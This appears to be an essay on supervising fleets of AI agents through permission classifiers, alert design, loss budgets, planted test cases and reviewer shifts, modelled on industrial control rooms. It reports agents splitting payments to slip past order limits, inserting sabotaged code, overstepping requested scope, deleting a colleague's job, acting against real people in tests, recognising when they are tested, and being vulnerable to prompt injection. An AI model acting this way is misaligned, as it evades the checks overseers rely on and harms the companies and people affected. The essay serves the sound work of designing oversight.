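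An independent stress test, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, used tasks that left the limits of the agent's authority deliberately unclear. According to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, the system missed 81% of the actions that exceeded those limits and blocked 19.8% of the others. One reason for the misses was that the classifier never saw some file edits. At those rates, the person would get about 20 alerts every ten minutes, of which about one in 200 would be real. The system should do better on ordinary work than on these tasks, but a company can't assume that a filter will perform as well on its own work as it did on the supplier's.

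The company should therefore use its own data to set the filter's threshold. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), the goal is to catch as many harmful actions as possible while keeping false alarms within a fixed limit. In the example, a limit of one or two alerts every ten minutes allows 0.6 to 1.6 false ones, so the filter can wrongly flag at most about 0.6% to 1.6% of harmless actions.

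An average false-alert rate can hide a problem with one agent. If the filter wrongly flagged 0.5% of harmless actions by each of 19 agents and 10.5% by the twentieth, the average would still be 1%, but the twentieth agent would produce more than half of the false alerts. The filter may be badly suited to that agent's task.

### Eight practices and how far people have tried them

Control rooms suggest eight practices for the rest of the design. People have tried some of them with agents, but others are only proposals.

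| Practice | Experience with agents |
|---|---|
| Block what can't be undone | In use |
| Write down a response for every alert | Proposed |
| Group alerts with one cause | Tried on cloud-system alerts, not on agents' actions |
| Show plans and departures from them | Plans and status displays tried; marking departures proposed |
| Confirm that the monitor is alive | Proposed |
| Insert known test cases | Used to test automatic monitors; tried on people in experiments |
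| Limit shifts | Proposed |
| Review the alert log monthly | Companies search logs, but a fixed monthly review is a proposal |

### Limits that don't depend on the person

Designers should first remove the decisions that nobody should have to make in a hurry. Claude Code's auto mode, for example, has more than 20 default rules for blocking actions such as mass deletion of cloud storage. Under a stricter rule, auto mode's classifier should never approve sending secrets outside the company, so a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. In one case at Anthropic, the classifier stopped an agent that was about to delete training jobs running on hundreds of chips.

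A company can't block every irreversible action, because an agent that writes to suppliers has to send messages and perhaps place orders. It can limit the size of each order, but *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) shows that an agent can get around such a limit by splitting a payment into small pieces. In the paper's tests, this attack succeeded every time when there was no limit on the total, and never when there was one.

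Several agents can also exceed a safe total together without any of them misbehaving. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulated 50 purchasing agents that could each place orders of up to $50,000, for a company willing to risk losing $250,000 in a day. When a price alert made it sensible for all of them to buy at once, every order passed its individual check. The company exceeded its limit in all 300 runs, with an average exposure of 2.4 times the limit.

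Mohammadi instead charges each order to a shared account before it goes out. The charge is a cautious estimate of what the company would still lose after cancelling or recovering what it could, which in the simulation was 52% of the price. A $15,000 order uses up $7,800 of the budget, so about 32 such orders fit. No run exceeded the limit, but the account let through only 14% of the orders in the rush, and some of the rest may have been good purchases. Stopping all the agents once losses reached the limit was less effective because the orders had already gone out, and exposure reached 2.2 times the limit if reports of losses arrived late.

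This is only a simulation, and the account works only if the charges are realistic. But it protects the company during a rush, when the person is least able to add up the orders.

### Alerts that tell the person what to do

An alert helps only if the person acts on it. Long and colleagues cite an experiment in which 94% of more than 100 developers failed to notice that a coding agent had inserted sabotage. Even when a monitor explicitly warned them, 56% accepted the malicious code. If the person in the example approved 56% of the harmful actions the filter flagged, the system would stop only about 1.2 of the three harmful actions an hour, compared with 2.7 if the filter's decision were final. The comparison is rough because accepting code is a different task from answering an alert, but it shows that letting a person overrule a filter can make the system less safe.

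Rejection should therefore be the default, and each type of alert should have a written response, as in alarm rationalization. One of Anthropic's examples shows what this could look like. A user told an agent "cancel my job", and the agent picked the running job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. A record for this kind of alert might be:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Alert | Agent wants to delete a job that the user didn't name |
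| Possible consequence | A colleague loses hours of work |
| How to confirm | Look up the job's owner in the scheduler, not in the agent's summary |
| Response | Approve if the user owns the job and confirms its name; otherwise reject |
| If nobody answers | The job keeps running and the agent does other work |

An agent can usually wait while the operator thinks, which is an advantage over a plant, where a drum keeps filling. The operator needs a deadline only when waiting does harm or when a monitor raises the alert after the agent has already acted.

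The alert also has to describe what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents causing trouble with people's files, and found that uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of them. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

The next step should be to group alerts that have the same cause. If a shared password expires and 12 agents start looking for another way in, the person should get one alert that they have lost access, with a list of what each is trying to do instead. As with the furnace burners, the group can hide a different problem. If one agent finds a colleague's password and tries to use it, that should raise its own alert.

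*AlertGuardian* (2026) describes the closest existing system, which handles alerts from large cloud services. It filters out noisy alerts, uses a language model to summarize the rest, and suggests changes to the rules that produced the noise. But faults in cloud services spread through known connections, while agents may share only the model they run on.

### A display of plans and departures

Laurynas Adomaitis, a researcher at the Swedish institute RISE, describes a colleague who may have seven agent terminals open at once. This works, but the terminals don't show how far each agent has got or how one agent's decisions affect another's work.

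Long and colleagues built a better display and tested it with 16 developers, who each did similar coding tasks with and without it. The display helped them divide the work into tasks, and showed each agent's state and which agents needed attention. With it, developers completed tasks at a 63% higher rate and supervised one more agent at their peak. But they did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting agents. The display made it easier to see that an agent had finished than to judge whether its work was good.

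A deviation-only display would go further by comparing each agent with its approved plan. If the plan is to edit three files and run the tests, the agent's row stays grey while it does that. The row turns orange if the agent opens a fourth file, contacts an outside server or takes three times as long as expected. Agents often have good reasons to change a plan, so most departures should only change the display. A departure should raise an alert only when it leads to a consequential action.

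### Testing the monitor and the person

The filter needs a heartbeat check like the one for alarm software. Every few minutes, the system could send the filter a simulated forbidden action and confirm that the alert reaches the person's screen. An agent's filter can also fail more safely than FirstEnergy's alarm processor did. If every consequential action needs the filter's approval, a stalled filter stops the agents instead of letting them run unsupervised.

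A filter that runs without faults can still classify poorly, so the company also needs to test it on cases with known answers. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions to test Anthropic's classifier. Anthropic used the results to improve the classifier, whose miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the improved version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, used examples that people had identified by hand to check a monitor that detects cheating.

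Test cases should include good work as well as bad, because a company that tests its filter only on harmful actions won't notice if the filter also rejects correct work. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) studied AI models that review other systems' decisions, and found that showing them a detailed record of the procedure could make them reject too much correct work. Showing the record was worthwhile only if a missed error did about 15 times as much harm as a false alarm.

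In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) suggest testing people in the same way, by planting known errors in agents' output and giving reviewers who miss them a break, different work or retraining. A few tests reveal little, though, because someone who misses 20% of harmful actions still has a 33% chance of catching five planted ones in a row. People may also start to assume that anything alarming is a test. The planted actions must be unable to take effect but should otherwise look like the real alerts around them.

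### Shifts, rotation and separate roles

In the permission-prompt study, testers rejected far fewer dangerous commands after 50 prompts. The person supervising 20 agents would reach 50 alerts in almost six hours at 1.4 alerts every ten minutes, and in about an hour and a half at 5.4. Shifts should therefore be shorter when the filter is noisier. Fifty is not a proven limit, since people may pay closer attention to alerts that are often real than to routine prompts.

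Mitchell and colleagues propose enforced breaks, and shifts that divide long or high-stakes tasks among several people. They also propose rotating people between tasks, or between doing a task with AI and doing it unaided. If two people took turns every two hours, each would get about 17 alerts before handing over. The agents, unlike a refinery, could pause consequential actions during the handover.

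The person who approves an agent's work should not benefit from its approval. A developer with a deadline has a reason to let a doubtful change through. But an independent reviewer knows less about the task, so a company might have the developer check the plan and the reviewer decide on dangerous actions. Mitchell and colleagues also want companies to drop productivity targets that discourage careful review.

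Breaks, rotation and separate roles don't depend on tired people noticing that they are tired. Another proposal, tracking whether reviewers spend less and less time on each decision, could detect fatigue, but it is also a form of workplace surveillance. Reviewers who know about it could wait longer before clicking.

### The monthly review

The monthly review should cover the alerts that people nearly always approve, the rules that produce the most false alerts, and the permissions that are no longer needed. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites research showing that a permission set in advance may not fit a later situation, so each permission should have an expiry date.

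Finding what the filter missed is harder. In a month of 160 working hours, the 20 agents would take 96,000 actions, and the filter would miss about 53 harmful ones. A random sample of 1,000 unflagged actions would have only a 43% chance of including at least one of them. The reviewer will usually learn more by starting with signs of damage, such as complaints, unexpected bills and requests to restore deleted files, and tracing them back to the actions that caused them.

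A monthly review is also too slow to catch serious incidents. UK AISI paused its riskiest evaluations after agents in one of its own tests acted against real people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute has since tightened internet access and begun monitoring tests as they run. Anthropic now searches the records of most of its internal agents' work, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. With faster checks like these in place, the monthly review can focus on whether they are working.

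### Where the analogy is weakest

A plant has physical limits and a known normal range, but an agent's bad work can look normal. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than they were asked to do. In the silent-defect study, the agents' faulty code passed the supplied tests.

A company can give agents artificial limits, though. A sandbox restricts which files and networks an agent can reach, much as a pipe restricts where liquid can go. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that letting Claude Code act freely inside a sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%. Some work also has an equivalent of the mass balance. If an agent merges lists of 4,000 and 3,000 customers with 500 names in common, the merged list should have 6,500. Plants can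 also look normal when they aren't, as happened at Toledo, where the water level stayed steady. But no sum like the customer count can show that an agent's market analysis has reached the wrong conclusion, so someone who understands the subject has to read work like that.

AI agents also differ from industrial plants in how they can be stopped. In the simulated plant that Vyas and Mercangöz used, a worsening fault first raises an alarm, then triggers an automatic safety function and finally stops the plant. An agent may have no safe place to stop. If someone halts it after it has moved 6,000 of 10,000 customer records to a new database, staff may not know which database to use for a new order.

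The best remedy is to plan the stopping points before the task begins, as plants also need to do. The agent can copy all the records while the old database stays in service, then switch over in a single step after someone has checked the copy. Planning stopping points works less well once the agent's actions have affected people outside the company. Nobody can recall an email that a supplier has read, so actions with outside effects should come as late in the task as possible.

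UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that some AI models recognize when they are being tested, which a plant doesn't do. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour at work. This affects the test cases in this design less, because they test the filter and the person rather than the agent. A sandbox also works whether or not the agent believes it is in a test. But neither the test cases nor the sandbox helps a company decide whether an agent is reliable enough to need less supervision, so the company should base that decision mainly on the agent's record in real work.

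That record may not last, because agents change with each new model. Engineers also modify plants, and they usually review each modification before it goes into service. A company could likewise rerun its test cases on a new model and start it with tighter limits. If the company checked 600 of the new model's actions and found none harmful, it could be about 95% confident that the true rate of harmful actions was below 0.5%. Twenty agents take 600 actions in an hour, but a person who spent a minute on each would need ten hours to check them.

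Replacing an agent's model is a bigger change than replacing a level gauge, because it can alter the agent's behaviour in every task at once. It can also weaken the monitoring. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that some oversight methods rely on properties of current models that may not persist. A company shouldn't automatically give a new model the autonomy it granted to the previous one.

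### Engaged people or automated review

Even with all eight practices, the person sees only one or two of every 100 actions. Mitchell and colleagues think such arrangements gradually make people worse at supervising, extending Bainbridge's argument about fading skills to those who supervise AI agents. They also fear a feedback loop. If developers train models on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the models will learn to produce confident summaries that discourage checking.

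Mitchell and colleagues therefore want systems to make people think at important moments. A reviewer might have to record a decision before seeing the agent's recommendation, or say what evidence would change their mind. People would also regularly do the underlying work without AI. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that users may dislike systems that make them rely less on AI. They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns results for people to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorize actions in the middle of a long plan.

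The first argument for automation is that people review individual actions badly. In the permission-prompt study, the classifier caught far more of the dangerous commands than the testers did, and only the testers got worse during a session. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, adds that human review becomes a bottleneck once agents run for hours or in parallel. Adomaitis describes a two-week trial in which agents building software together got stuck in loops when each intermediate result had to be perfect before they could continue. They made progress only once they were allowed to fix imperfect code later. Anthropic, which published Vorwerck's article, sells the automated alternative, but the programmer Simon Willison (2026) also prefers it to constant approvals. Willison worries less about accidental damage by agents than about prompt injection, in which someone hides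 malicious instructions in material that an agent reads. Willison would therefore rather keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm.

In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a study of 16 users, 14 said they would use auto mode only for low-stakes tasks. Their caution is reasonable, but they would fall back on manual review, and only three of the 16 read permission prompts carefully. Thirteen clicked "Always Allow" just to make the prompts go away.

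The case for automation is much stronger for routine actions. Nobody can give 600 actions an hour the kind of thought that Mitchell and colleagues want, and trying would use up the attention people need for plans, irreversible decisions and finished work. Questions and delays are also most likely to be worth the annoyance at those points.

The harder disagreement is over whether people can keep their judgement if they do only that. Mitchell and colleagues base their warning mostly on research on other kinds of automation and early studies of AI use, and they have not tested their remedies on people supervising agents. A company could test one remedy fairly cheaply by having half of its reviewers spend a morning each week doing the work without AI, then comparing after six months how many planted errors each half caught.
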